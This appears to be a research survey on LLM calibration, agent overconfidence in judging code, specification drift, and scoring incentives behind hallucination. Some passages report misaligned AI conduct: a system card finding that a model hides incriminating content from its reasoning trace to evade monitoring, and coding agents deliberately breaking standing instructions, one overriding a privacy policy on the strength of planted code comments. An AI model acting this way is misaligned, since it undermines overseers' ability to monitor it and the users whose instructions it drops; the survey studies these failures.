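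The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their guesses were only slightly more accurate, with an average score of 54.2 percent compared with 52.8 percent, but their stated confidence was much lower, at 53.5 percent compared with 66.5 percent. Average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models, and every reasoning model had a lower ECE than every chat model.

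This is fairly strong evidence for that task, but the chat models included some older and smaller ones, such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. In LifeEval, a model can also estimate its chance of success from facts about human lifespans, whereas a code reviewer has no such data and has to judge whether its own reading of the code is right.

Other work gives mixed evidence on how well reasoning models are calibrated. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that reasoning models are better calibrated, but notes that these findings are only observational. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats overconfidence in reasoning models as an unsolved problem. It reports that the models' stated confidence values cluster before calibration training, which makes them harder to correct with reinforcement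 learning. Both claims can be true, since reasoning models may be better calibrated than chat models but still overconfident.

The LifeEval result doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result either, because Michael and colleagues compared figures stated by different finished models.

### Agents judging their own code

The closest evidence on code review comes from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent using the same model then estimated the probability of success, either before any work began or after reading the finished patch (a set of code changes). These agents could read the project's files but not the test results.

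| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after reading the patch | AUROC before any work | AUROC after reading the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The agents were far too optimistic, and their estimates did little to separate good patches from bad ones. Gemini's estimates averaged 99 percent before work began. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before any code was written than after they read the patch, though none of the individual differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the models from how hard the task is.

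Jin and Chen's reviewers had the opposite bias, rejecting too much correct code. The two results are compatible because the studies differ. Jin and Chen used short functions, half of them correct, and asked for a verdict. The SWE-bench Pro patches changed 107 lines in four files on average, and most failed. Under the same assumptions as the earlier d′ calculations, an AUROC of 0.58 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, compared with about 2.6 for GPT-4o on HumanEval with the short prompt. Reviewers of the larger patches could barely distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones, so a general tendency to approve would produce severe overconfidence.

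Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates of the chance of success during the work. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27 percent. The estimate fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating whether a patch was correct made it less overconfident. In one case, a standard reviewer gave an 85 percent chance of being correct to a one-line patch that failed. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25 percent after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

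Across all the tasks, this prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But GPT's confidence fell almost as much on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points), so the prompt did not make it better at telling them apart. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on bad patches than on good ones, but the differences were not statistically significant.

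Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction that fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success, improved GPT's calibration even more, bringing its ECE down to 0.01. It keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. The corrected estimates would be almost perfectly calibrated but still nearly useless for deciding which patches to check.

Calibration for one property of code may not carry over to another. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier work tested calibration on general questions or on whether code functions correctly, not on whether it is secure. A model's confidence could be well calibrated on whether a login page works but far too high on whether the page is secure.

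### When different kinds of confidence disagree

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) directly compared a smaller agent's stated confidence with token probabilities. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, in text-based household tasks, text adventure games and a simulated online shop. At each step, it stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed.

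Before calibration training, the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence was between 0.46 and 0.58. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, predicted success better in all three environments. Hathidara then trained the agent with a reward based on the Brier score. The AUROC of stated confidence rose to between 0.68 and 0.85, while that of token entropy fell below chance, to 0.40 in the adventure games and 0.43 in the shop. The model had become more certain about its tokens in general, and most certain on steps that led to failure.

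The same training can therefore improve one kind of confidence and damage another. This is another reason not to use the GPT-4 result as evidence about the confidence figures that models output.

The gains from training look larger than they are. In one comparison using the shop, the untrained agent gave a readable confidence figure in only 8 percent of samples. Hathidara counted missing figures as 50 percent, which partly explains the agent's near-chance score. A simple predictor that used only the step number and output length also reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86, higher than the trained agent's in two of the three environments. The stated figures still carried some information after Hathidara controlled for these two variables.

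In live household tasks, training reduced the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could identify from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task, which is closer to what a reviewer needs to do.

Developers may also mean something broader by "calibration". According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the card describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The summary also says that the model scored best of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure. It may well be more trustworthy as a result, but this isn't evidence of a low ECE, because a model can hedge or decline more often without the confidence figures it still gives matching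 its accuracy.

### Do explanations support the verdict?

Jin and Chen tested whether the models' explanations agreed with their own verdicts. They gave GPT-4o each verdict and its explanation, and instructed it to label the pair as consistent, contradictory or unclear without judging the code. The test covered the explanation prompt and the full prompt.

The contradictions went in different directions for different models:

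| Model | Contradictions | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | Rejects code that its explanation supports (93%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | Accepts code that its explanation faults (88%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | Accepts code that its explanation faults (73%) |
| Mistral Small | 158 | Accepts code that its explanation faults (72%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's contradictions were more evenly split.

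GPT-4o may contradict itself because it had to give its verdict first. It could write "No", then go through the code and find nothing wrong. Jin and Chen did not test this explanation. A developer can at least spot such a contradiction easily, and it is a good reason to disregard the rejection.

Gemini's contradictions are harder to interpret. If the code was faulty, the explanation may have been right and the verdict wrong. Some contradictions may have been reasonable reviews that accepted the code but mentioned a possible problem, although the grader was supposed to count an explanation as contradictory only if it argued that the code was incorrect.

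Outright contradictions were not very common. Jin and Chen's counts add up to 63 contradictory or unclear explanations for GPT-4o and 313 for Gemini. Each model gave roughly 2,900 verdicts under these two prompts, so the rates are about 2 percent and 11 percent if the grader checked every verdict.

Most wrong verdicts had explanations that supported them. Based on the published error rates, GPT-4o rejected correct code about 1,100 times under the two prompts. Even if all 57 of its contradictory rejections were among these, they would account for only about one in twenty. When a model invents a requirement and rejects code for breaking it, the explanation is consistent with the verdict, so checking consistency would miss many of the failures described earlier.

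### Do explanations identify the fault?

Jin and Chen also looked at cases where a model correctly rejected faulty code under the full prompt. They used GPT-4o to compare the model's explanation with two labels, one for the type of bug, such as a wrong operator or missing logic, and one for its symptom, such as incorrect output or a program that never stops.

The explanations matched the symptom in 91 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but the type of bug in only 38 to 75 percent. Jin and Chen conclude that models are good at describing what goes wrong but much less reliable at explaining why.

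The high symptom scores are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. There are only a few possible symptoms, and for many small faults the symptom is that a function returns the wrong result. A model that has already rejected the code could often match the label by saying that the code's output is incorrect, without understanding the fault.

The scores for identifying the type of bug may be too harsh. For the digit-counting program whose loop stops at 12, the model's explanation identified the faulty condition and proposed continuing the loop until the number reached zero. A developer would know what to fix from that explanation, but the grader marked the diagnosis wrong because it described the problem as missing logic and the official label was a misused value.

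Match rates also depended heavily on the type of bug. When something was missing from the code, 81 percent of the explanations matched the label, but when the code contained something extra, 55 percent named the wrong type. Missing logic may be easier to recognise, or the models may get these cases right because they tend to say "a step is missing" out of habit. Many of their false rejections also claimed that something was missing.

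GPT-4o was the grader in both tests and one of the five models tested. Jin and Chen cite evidence that model judges can favour text resembling their own, so comparisons between GPT-4o and the other models need particular care.

A longer reasoning trace doesn't necessarily make an explanation more trustworthy. Hu and colleagues describe research suggesting that when reasoning models reflect on an answer, they mostly confirm it. A remark such as "I have double-checked this" may therefore be little evidence that the answer is right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its trace, and less likely to include incriminating information. This makes the absence of a warning sign in a trace weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. However, OpenAI based the finding largely on tests that instructed the model to evade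 monitoring, so it doesn't show that ordinary explanations of code are misleading.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Researchers can also estimate how reliable a model is by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. When the answers are programs, researchers can compare what they do rather than how they are written.

Suppose a model writes two programs to calculate the mean of a list. For the numbers 2 and 3, one returns 2.5 and the other returns 2. We can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer.

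Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound. Let E be the probability that a randomly generated program gives the wrong output on a random input, and let I be the probability that two such programs give different outputs. Two programs can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, so:

I ≤ P(program 1 is wrong) + P(program 2 is wrong) = 2E

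If the programs disagree 30 percent of the time, the error rate must be at least 15 percent. Disagreement gives only a lower bound, since programs that never disagree could still have any error rate.

The researchers had 16 models write ten programs for each task and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs. The table gives averages across the models.

| Benchmark | Tasks with errors that disagreement flagged | Average error, all tasks | Average error where no programs disagreed |
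|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 69% | 30% | 19% |
| HumanEval | 66% | 11% | 5% |

Disagreement between a model's programs for the same task caught about two thirds of the tasks on which the model made errors. Valentin and colleagues say the method produces no false positives, but this applies to tasks, not individual programs. If nine programs are right and one is wrong, the method correctly detects that the model can make an error on the task, even though a developer may have received one of the nine correct programs.

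The guarantee also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. If a specification doesn't say what the mean of an empty list should be, one program may return zero and another may raise an error, and both would be acceptable. Their disagreement would then reveal a gap in the specification, which is useful to know about, but not a mistake by the model.

Comparing programs cannot reveal an error that the model repeats in all of them. If all ten programs round the mean down, their outputs agree but are all wrong. Generating more programs helps, but the gains shrink. For GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs per task flagged 40 percent of the tasks with errors, ten flagged 72 percent, and fifty flagged 81 percent with about five times as much computation as ten.

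Using different models doesn't necessarily remove the blind spot. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models estimated before starting work whether an attempt would succeed. They agreed on 87 percent of tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers asked the models to look for bugs before estimating, they agreed on 44 percent of tasks, and 38 percent of those predictions were right.

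The same limit should apply to repeated code reviews, although neither study tested them. Asking a model to review the same function ten times could reveal a verdict that changes between runs, but it would not reveal an error the model makes every time, such as requesting an unnecessary type check.

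## How does reasoning drift from its specification?

Specification drift is an unannounced change in the standard a model works to. Repeated answers can agree with each other and still all depart from what the user asked for, so finding drift means checking the result against the original requirements.

### Three senses of drift

People use the term for three different things:

- The standard shifts within one chain of reasoning, as when a reviewer ends up judging the mean function as a statistics library.
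- Earlier requirements lose force over many turns. A user says at the start of a session that a program must never delete files, and twenty requests later the agent adds code that deletes them.
- A document and its code diverge as people maintain them. A team changes a price limit in the code but leaves the old limit in the specification.

Only the shifting standard and the fading requirement are failures of model reasoning. *The Spec Growth Engine* notes that research on software architecture described stale specifications before coding agents existed. But an agent that follows a stale specification exactly will write the wrong program. The paper proposes blocking any code change that makes one component depend on another unless the specification declares that dependency. This would catch some mismatches between code and specification, but not the outdated price limit.

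Most measurements of drift in model reasoning use several turns, which let researchers compare each answer with the requirements so far.

### Drift and contradiction

*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) formally defines drift across turns. Its benchmark has 816 test problems, in which a model schedules events, seats people around a table, or matches people with attributes such as a pet and a profession. The user adds one to three constraints per turn for 4 to 10 turns. After each addition, the model must give a complete solution that meets every constraint so far.

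After each answer, an extraction step picks out the new constraints and adds them to a running record. A solver checks whether any solution could satisfy the whole record, and whether the model's solution does. If L is the record at a given turn and A is the model's answer:

Contradiction: ¬SAT(L)

Drift: SAT(L) ∧ ¬Satisfies(A, L)

SAT(L) means that at least one solution satisfies everything in L.

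Suppose Ana, Bob and Cara will each give a talk on a different day from Monday to Wednesday. The user says in the first turn that Bob can't speak on Tuesday, and in the second that Ana must speak before Bob. Two schedules satisfy these constraints, and Bob speaks on Wednesday in both.

If the model answers "Ana on Monday, Bob on Tuesday, Cara on Wednesday", it meets the newer constraint but breaks the older one. This is drift because the record is satisfiable but the answer violates it.

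Now suppose the extraction step misreads the second message and records that Bob must speak on Tuesday. No schedule can satisfy the record, so the record contains a contradiction whatever the model answers.

The extraction step could also miss the first constraint. The schedule with Bob on Tuesday would then satisfy the record and not count as drift, even though the user had ruled it out. Kawada's accuracy score would reflect this error because it uses the user's true constraints, but the measure of drift uses only the record.

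Kawada tested four open-weight models with several methods, including a plain prompt, a prompt that contained the record, and a repair method that gives the model up to two more attempts when a check fails. If the record contradicts itself, the solver finds a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a group of constraints that conflict but would no longer conflict if any one were removed. In the misread example, this is the pair of entries about Bob and Tuesday. If the record is satisfiable but the answer breaks it, the model receives only a general notice of the conflict.

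| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, record in prompt | Accuracy, repair | Drift as a share of errors left after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 38.2% | 98.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 53.7% | 68.7% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1% | 50.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Repair improved accuracy for every model, but almost all the remaining errors were cases of drift. Kawada concludes that after repair, models rarely contradict themselves but still forget earlier commitments. The published counts give only limited support for this conclusion.

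Records rarely contradicted themselves, even before repair. Across all of Qwen3-8B's attempts, the checks found 12,089 conflicts between an answer and the record, but only one contradictory record. Every problem in the benchmark has a solution that meets all the user's real constraints, so a record can contradict itself only through an extraction error.

Drift in this sense also doesn't require forgetting. The record includes the constraints the user has just stated, so breaking one immediately counts as drift. In one seating problem, Qwen3-8B with the plain prompt put Charlie next to Frank right after the user had forbidden it. Two turns later, it put Karen in seat 4, which does look like forgetting, because the user had fixed her in seat 3 at the start.

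Accuracy fell steeply as constraints accumulated. Under the repair method, it fell from 72 percent in the first turn to 6 percent in the tenth for Qwen3-8B, and from 93 to 40 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Forgetting may explain part of this, but a puzzle with a dozen constraints is also harder than one with two. Errors in the first turn can't come from forgetting an earlier turn.

The drift counts may also include some errors that don't fit the definition. Kawada classes every wrong answer after repair as drift or contradiction, so no wrong answer is counted as satisfying the record but breaking a constraint missing from it. For that to be accurate, the extraction of constraints would have to be almost perfect. For gpt-oss-20b, Kawada reports conflicts with the record on 2,402 turns, a third of which ended with a correct answer. That leaves about 1,600 wrong answers, fewer than the 1,774 counted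 as drift, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Kawada logged these checks only for the repair method, so the share of drift under an ordinary prompt is unknown. The study's clearest practical lesson is that checking a model's record of the constraints isn't enough. A scheduling assistant could repeat every constraint correctly and still return a schedule that breaks one.

### When a specification emerges gradually

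Coding agents also have to track requirements when a user builds a program request by request. In *StaminaBench*, Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents build a small web server and then asked for up to 100 rounds of changes. They tested seven open-weight models with several kinds of agent software. Without feedback from the tests, the best combination of model and software passed an average of only 6.2 turns, including the initial build, before its first failure.

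Those failures aren't necessarily drift, because each round combined five changes and a failed test could mean that the agent had either dropped an old requirement or made a mistake with a new one.

Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, compare gradual and complete specifications more directly. They turned 20 machine learning papers into programming tasks with 371 components to check, and tested two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, under two conditions. In one, the agent received about 60 requests that gradually revealed the design. In the other, it received the complete paper in a single prompt. They call the loss of faithfulness to the design when it is revealed gradually SLUMP.

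A model inspected the finished code and gave each component a score:

- 0 if it was missing
- 1 if its logic was wrong
- 2 if it was a simplified version of the design
- 3 if it worked in the same way but took a different form
- 4 if it closely matched the design.

Two people independently scored a sample of 120 components, and each agreed with the model exactly on at least 86 percent.

The researchers also measured reuse, the share of the functions and other elements offered by separate modules that the rest of the program actually used. Their combined score gives equal weight to the average component score, M, and to reuse, R:

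combined score = ½ × (M / 4) + ½ × R

Claude Code scored ½ × (2.718 / 4) + ½ × 0.149 = 0.414 with gradual requests and 0.530 with the full paper, so its SLUMP was 0.116.

| Agent | Specification | Component score (0–4) | Reuse (0–1) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Gradual | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Claude Code | Complete | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Codex | Gradual | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |
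| Codex | Complete | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |

Claude Code had a higher combined score with the full specification on 16 of 20 papers, and Codex did on 14 of 20. But lower reuse accounted for about two thirds of Claude Code's average drop in score without the full specification, and almost all of Codex's. Low reuse may mean that the final program bypasses something the user asked for earlier, but a program can also meet its requirements while reusing very little. Codex implemented the components almost equally well in both conditions, so its results are weak evidence of drift from the requirements themselves.

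One of the tasks shows a genuine loss. The conversation had settled on a design for a neural network that updates three kinds of information, including the coordinates of points in space. The agent first built a module that did this, but when it later assembled the final network, it bypassed the module and left out the coordinate update. When given the full paper, the same agent kept all three updates.

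The agent's own tests did not reliably reveal such losses, because they tended to check the program it had written rather than the one the user had described. In the runs where requests came gradually, the share of tests passed had little relation to the combined score.

The two conditions also differ in how much the agent knows. An audit found that the conversations explicitly specified about two thirds of a paper's components on average. Nearly all the rest could be inferred, though sometimes ambiguously. An agent might therefore score lower because it guessed a detail wrongly, not because it lost a requirement it had already received. Yan and colleagues note that they measure only the final result and do not track changes during a session.

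One tested remedy, ProjectGuard, keeps a record of the project outside the conversation. One part of the record holds the user's design commitments and the decisions that follow from them. The other describes the current code, including its files and the connections between them. Before each request, the system uses both parts to write a short brief for the agent. The record can change when the user revises the design, but it leaves out suggestions the user has not accepted.

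On Claude Code, ProjectGuard raised the average component score from 2.718 to 3.000. The share of the gap it recovered is:

(3.000 − 2.718) / (3.031 − 2.718) = 0.90

The number of fully faithful components rose substantially, from 118 to 181, but the 90 percent figure makes the improvement look more consistent than it was. Recovery on individual papers averaged 51 percent and ranged from −200 to 250 percent. A paper with a very small gap can produce an extreme percentage, so neither average is ideal. Codex had almost no component gap to recover, though ProjectGuard improved Codex's reuse on 15 of the 19 papers with a usable score.

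### Updating old code

Drift can also happen in a single request. When a developer asks a model to update a program without changing its behaviour, the old program acts as the specification. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Purnachandra Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked 11 models to convert 60 short pieces of Python 2 code to Python 3 with each of three prompts, for a total of 1,980 attempts.

Twenty of the pieces contained semantic traps, where the converted code can run without errors but behave differently. The most common was division. In Python 2, dividing whole numbers rounds the result down, so `5/2` gives 2. In Python 3, `5/2` gives 2.5, so a faithful conversion has to use `5//2`.

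The same problem occurs with `sum(xs)/len(xs)`. For the numbers 2 and 3, it returns 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. A developer writing a new function for the mean would want 2.5. But if the task is to preserve the old code's behavior in Python 3, the function should still return 2, so a model that leaves the line unchanged has failed the task.

The researchers ran each conversion and compared its results with those of the original:

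| Type of code | Attempts that changed behaviour |
|---|---|
| Semantic traps | 39.7% |
| Outdated syntax or functions | 12.7% |
| Controls that needed no real change | 7.0% |

The rate was 57 percent for traps involving numbers. Two models produced 40 of the 46 failures on the controls. Without them, the rates work out to about 36 percent for semantic traps and 1 percent for controls, so models that often fail on any code do not explain the contrast.

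The rate also depends on how "changed behaviour" is defined. The comparison was strict about types, so it counted a change from the whole number 2 to the decimal number 2.0, such as when `4/2` is run in Python 3 instead of Python 2. Python's ordinary equality test treats the two as equal, and under that test the rate for semantic traps fell to about 26.7 percent. The strict comparison is reasonable because 2.0 can't be used as a position in a list, for example, but many programs would work the same with either value.

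The worst-performing prompt stressed the code's contract with its callers, the other programs that depend on it. Across all types of code, behaviour changed in about 32 percent of attempts with this prompt, compared with 24 percent for a minimal prompt and 19 percent for a direct instruction to preserve behaviour. Purnachandra Reddy and colleagues suggest that the contract prompt led models to write more elaborate, "safer" code, but they did not test this explanation.

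Part of the difference may come from how the code was extracted. The contract prompt also led many models to surround their code with prose, which makes the code harder for a program to extract. An earlier, simpler extractor had raised the failure rate on the controls from 7 to about 23 percent. The final extractor is better, but the paper doesn't show that it works equally well for all three prompts.

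The researchers then gave each model the old code and its own conversion, without saying who had written it, and asked whether the two behaved the same way. Of the 262 conversions that had fallen into a semantic trap, the models approved 83 (31.7 percent).

Models varied widely around this average. Six approved none of their faulty conversions, while three approved between 77 and 100 percent of theirs and accounted for 70 of the 83 misses. In one review, a model correctly explained that `/` rounds down in Python 2 but not in Python 3. It then compared the text of the programs instead of their results, and concluded that the behaviour was the same because both versions used `/`.

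The six models with no misses may not be good reviewers either. A model that rejects every conversion would also have no misses, and the paper doesn't report how often the models rejected correct conversions. Jin and Chen found that some models reject most of the correct code they review.

### Forgetting, misreading or a competing goal?

The final output alone doesn't show why a requirement is missing from it. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) describes sessions in which later output omitted a constraint the user had set. It wasn't possible to tell from the records alone whether the model had failed to take in the constraint or had lost it later.

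The most familiar explanation for drift is forgetting. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with a standing instruction to run tests after every edit. The agent runs them for the first few turns and then stops, although the instruction is still in its prompt. The paper attributes this to the model paying more attention to recent messages as the conversation grows.

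Measurements are consistent with agents gradually following instructions less often, but not abandoning them completely. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), the odds that an agent followed an instruction fell by an average of about 5.6 percent with each function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that initially complied 90 percent of the time would comply about 83 percent of the time after ten more functions. The actual decline was uneven, and agents that skipped the instruction early still followed it 55 percent of the time later.

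Models also follow some instructions for longer than others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 3, at turn 13 of a debugging session, included a required incident number in every response but broke a ban on bullet points in 63 percent of them. This suggests that the model had not lost its instructions altogether, since it should then have dropped the incident number too. The number may have persisted because it appeared in the model's earlier responses, where the absence of bullet points is much harder to notice.

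The term "forgetting" can also be misleading when the information is still in the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, asked small models to move unlocked files without touching locked ones. Background events switched a file's lock on or off, and the announcement named the file but not its new state. The model could always work out the state from the history in its prompt.

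When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning first, 22.8 percent of its relevant commands targeted a locked file. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4 and 2.3 percent, even when the researchers removed all its earlier reasoning from the prompt. The evidence was in the model's context throughout, but the model needed to reason about what it implied.

The model's old notes sometimes made things worse. In 75 cases, the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before an event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when its notes were in the prompt and in 10 when they weren't.

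When a model goes wrong within a single request, misreading is a more natural explanation than forgetting, because there is no long conversation in which to lose track of the task. In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) gave models the grammar of an invented programming language and asked them to write programs for a robot from step-by-step instructions. On a difficult set with meaningless keywords, 38 percent of GPT-5.2's programs followed the grammar, but only 16 percent of all its programs left the robot in the right final state. More than half of its valid programs therefore left the robot in the wrong state.

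The strictest measure in that study required the program to have exactly the intended structure. GPT-5-mini met it in only 6 percent of cases, but its programs achieved the right final state in 60.5 percent. Many of those programs used different steps to reach the same result, which is a less serious departure from the instructions.

A model may also understand an instruction, still have it in context, and act on something else. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent received 12 programming requests and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the agent was instructed to export users' records without anonymising them and was told that this was authorised. In the reverse experiment, it was instructed to anonymise them.

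The researchers ran each experiment with and without code comments that argued against the instruction. Some comments were casual suggestions from a colleague, and others looked like urgent legal notices. They ran each version ten times.

GPT-5 mini almost never broke the instruction to export full records without comments arguing for more privacy, but broke it nearly every time with them. Those comments also moved Haiku strongly towards privacy. Comments arguing for less privacy had little effect on either model. Simple forgetting can't explain the effect of the comments, since the instruction and the number of requests were the same with and without them.

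The difference between the two directions is weaker evidence for a competing goal than it looks, because forgetting could also produce it. In another experiment, an agent was instructed to put passwords directly in the code. If it forgot that instruction, it would probably return to its usual habit of keeping passwords out, which would look like a preference for security. An agent that forgot the opposite instruction would follow the same habit without breaking a rule.

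Saebo and colleagues therefore had another model look for explicit signs that an agent knew it was breaking its instruction. In an experiment that favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini's deliberate violations rose from 0 percent at the start to 100 percent by the ninth request. But in the password experiment without comments, the violations showed no clear intent, and the researchers suggest they may have been failures to follow the instruction. The same agent can apparently drift for different reasons in different tasks.

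The models also differed in which value prevailed. Under pressure from comments, Grok moved away from privacy and exported full records despite an instruction to anonymise them. In one case, it acknowledged the policy and then overrode it, citing a comment from an "Analytics Lead".

Following such comments may not always be a mistake. A notice that lawyers have banned the export of personal data could reflect a real change in company policy, and a careful programmer would stop to ask before continuing. The agent's error is to settle the conflict by itself. Grok sometimes told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them, which gave the user a chance to object. Saebo and colleagues count this as a violation, but it isn't specification drift as defined earlier, because the agent announced the change.

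## Why do these failures occur, and does more reasoning help?

Researchers have proposed several causes for these failures. The most fully worked-out explanation is that developers score models in a way that rewards guessing. This would explain why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why a model reviewing code so often answers "no".

### The incentive to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that hallucinations begin in pre-training and persist through later training because most language model tests give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

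The argument about pre-training extends the earlier result that a well-calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate. Imagine a classifier that has to sort a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each. Any language model can do this job if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often the model itself generates errors:

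err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_c is the classifier's error rate, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. A person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If δ is also tiny and the classifier misjudges 20 percent of the mixture, the model must generate errors at least about 40 percent of the time.

A related bound depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays, even if every date in the data is correct.

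These bounds matter most for obscure facts that a model has to recall. A model reviewing code has the specification and the code in its prompt, so the second half of the argument, about scoring, is more relevant to that task.

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. The expected score for answering is:

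p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining earns 0, so the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. Answering beats abstaining when:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives:

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The left side simplifies to p − t, so answering pays only when p > t.

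For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. With a 70 percent chance, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct penalty.

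Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the preprint examines use binary scoring and give no credit for abstaining. One of them is SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes its tests or fails.

Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the preprint, compares two of the company's reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In the table below, the first three columns give the article's percentages, and the last three give the points each model would earn per 100 questions under different penalties.

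| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty for wrong answers, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores far higher than o4-mini, but a model that always abstained would score higher than both.

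### Replies and later tests

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that guessing is the best strategy under binary scoring, but not how much of the hallucination in actual models comes from that incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the first paper names two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but doesn't separate their effects empirically.

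*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a language model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, because it only computes the next token. On this view, incentives affect the style of a model's output, but the model still has to generate something.

This is correct about the mechanism, but it doesn't refute the argument, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens that training can make more or less likely. The two OpenAI models abstained on 52 percent and 1 percent of the same kind of question, so they differ in much more than style.

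*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also provides evidence that abstention can depend on a model's confidence. Google's Gemma 27B tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39 percent, without being told when to do so. When given a threshold, the model took it into account but gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

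Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

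The models therefore responded to having the option not to answer, but hardly at all to the stakes. In a further test, Moon gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices still barely changed as the threshold moved, although some models also relied on their own judgment of the answer.

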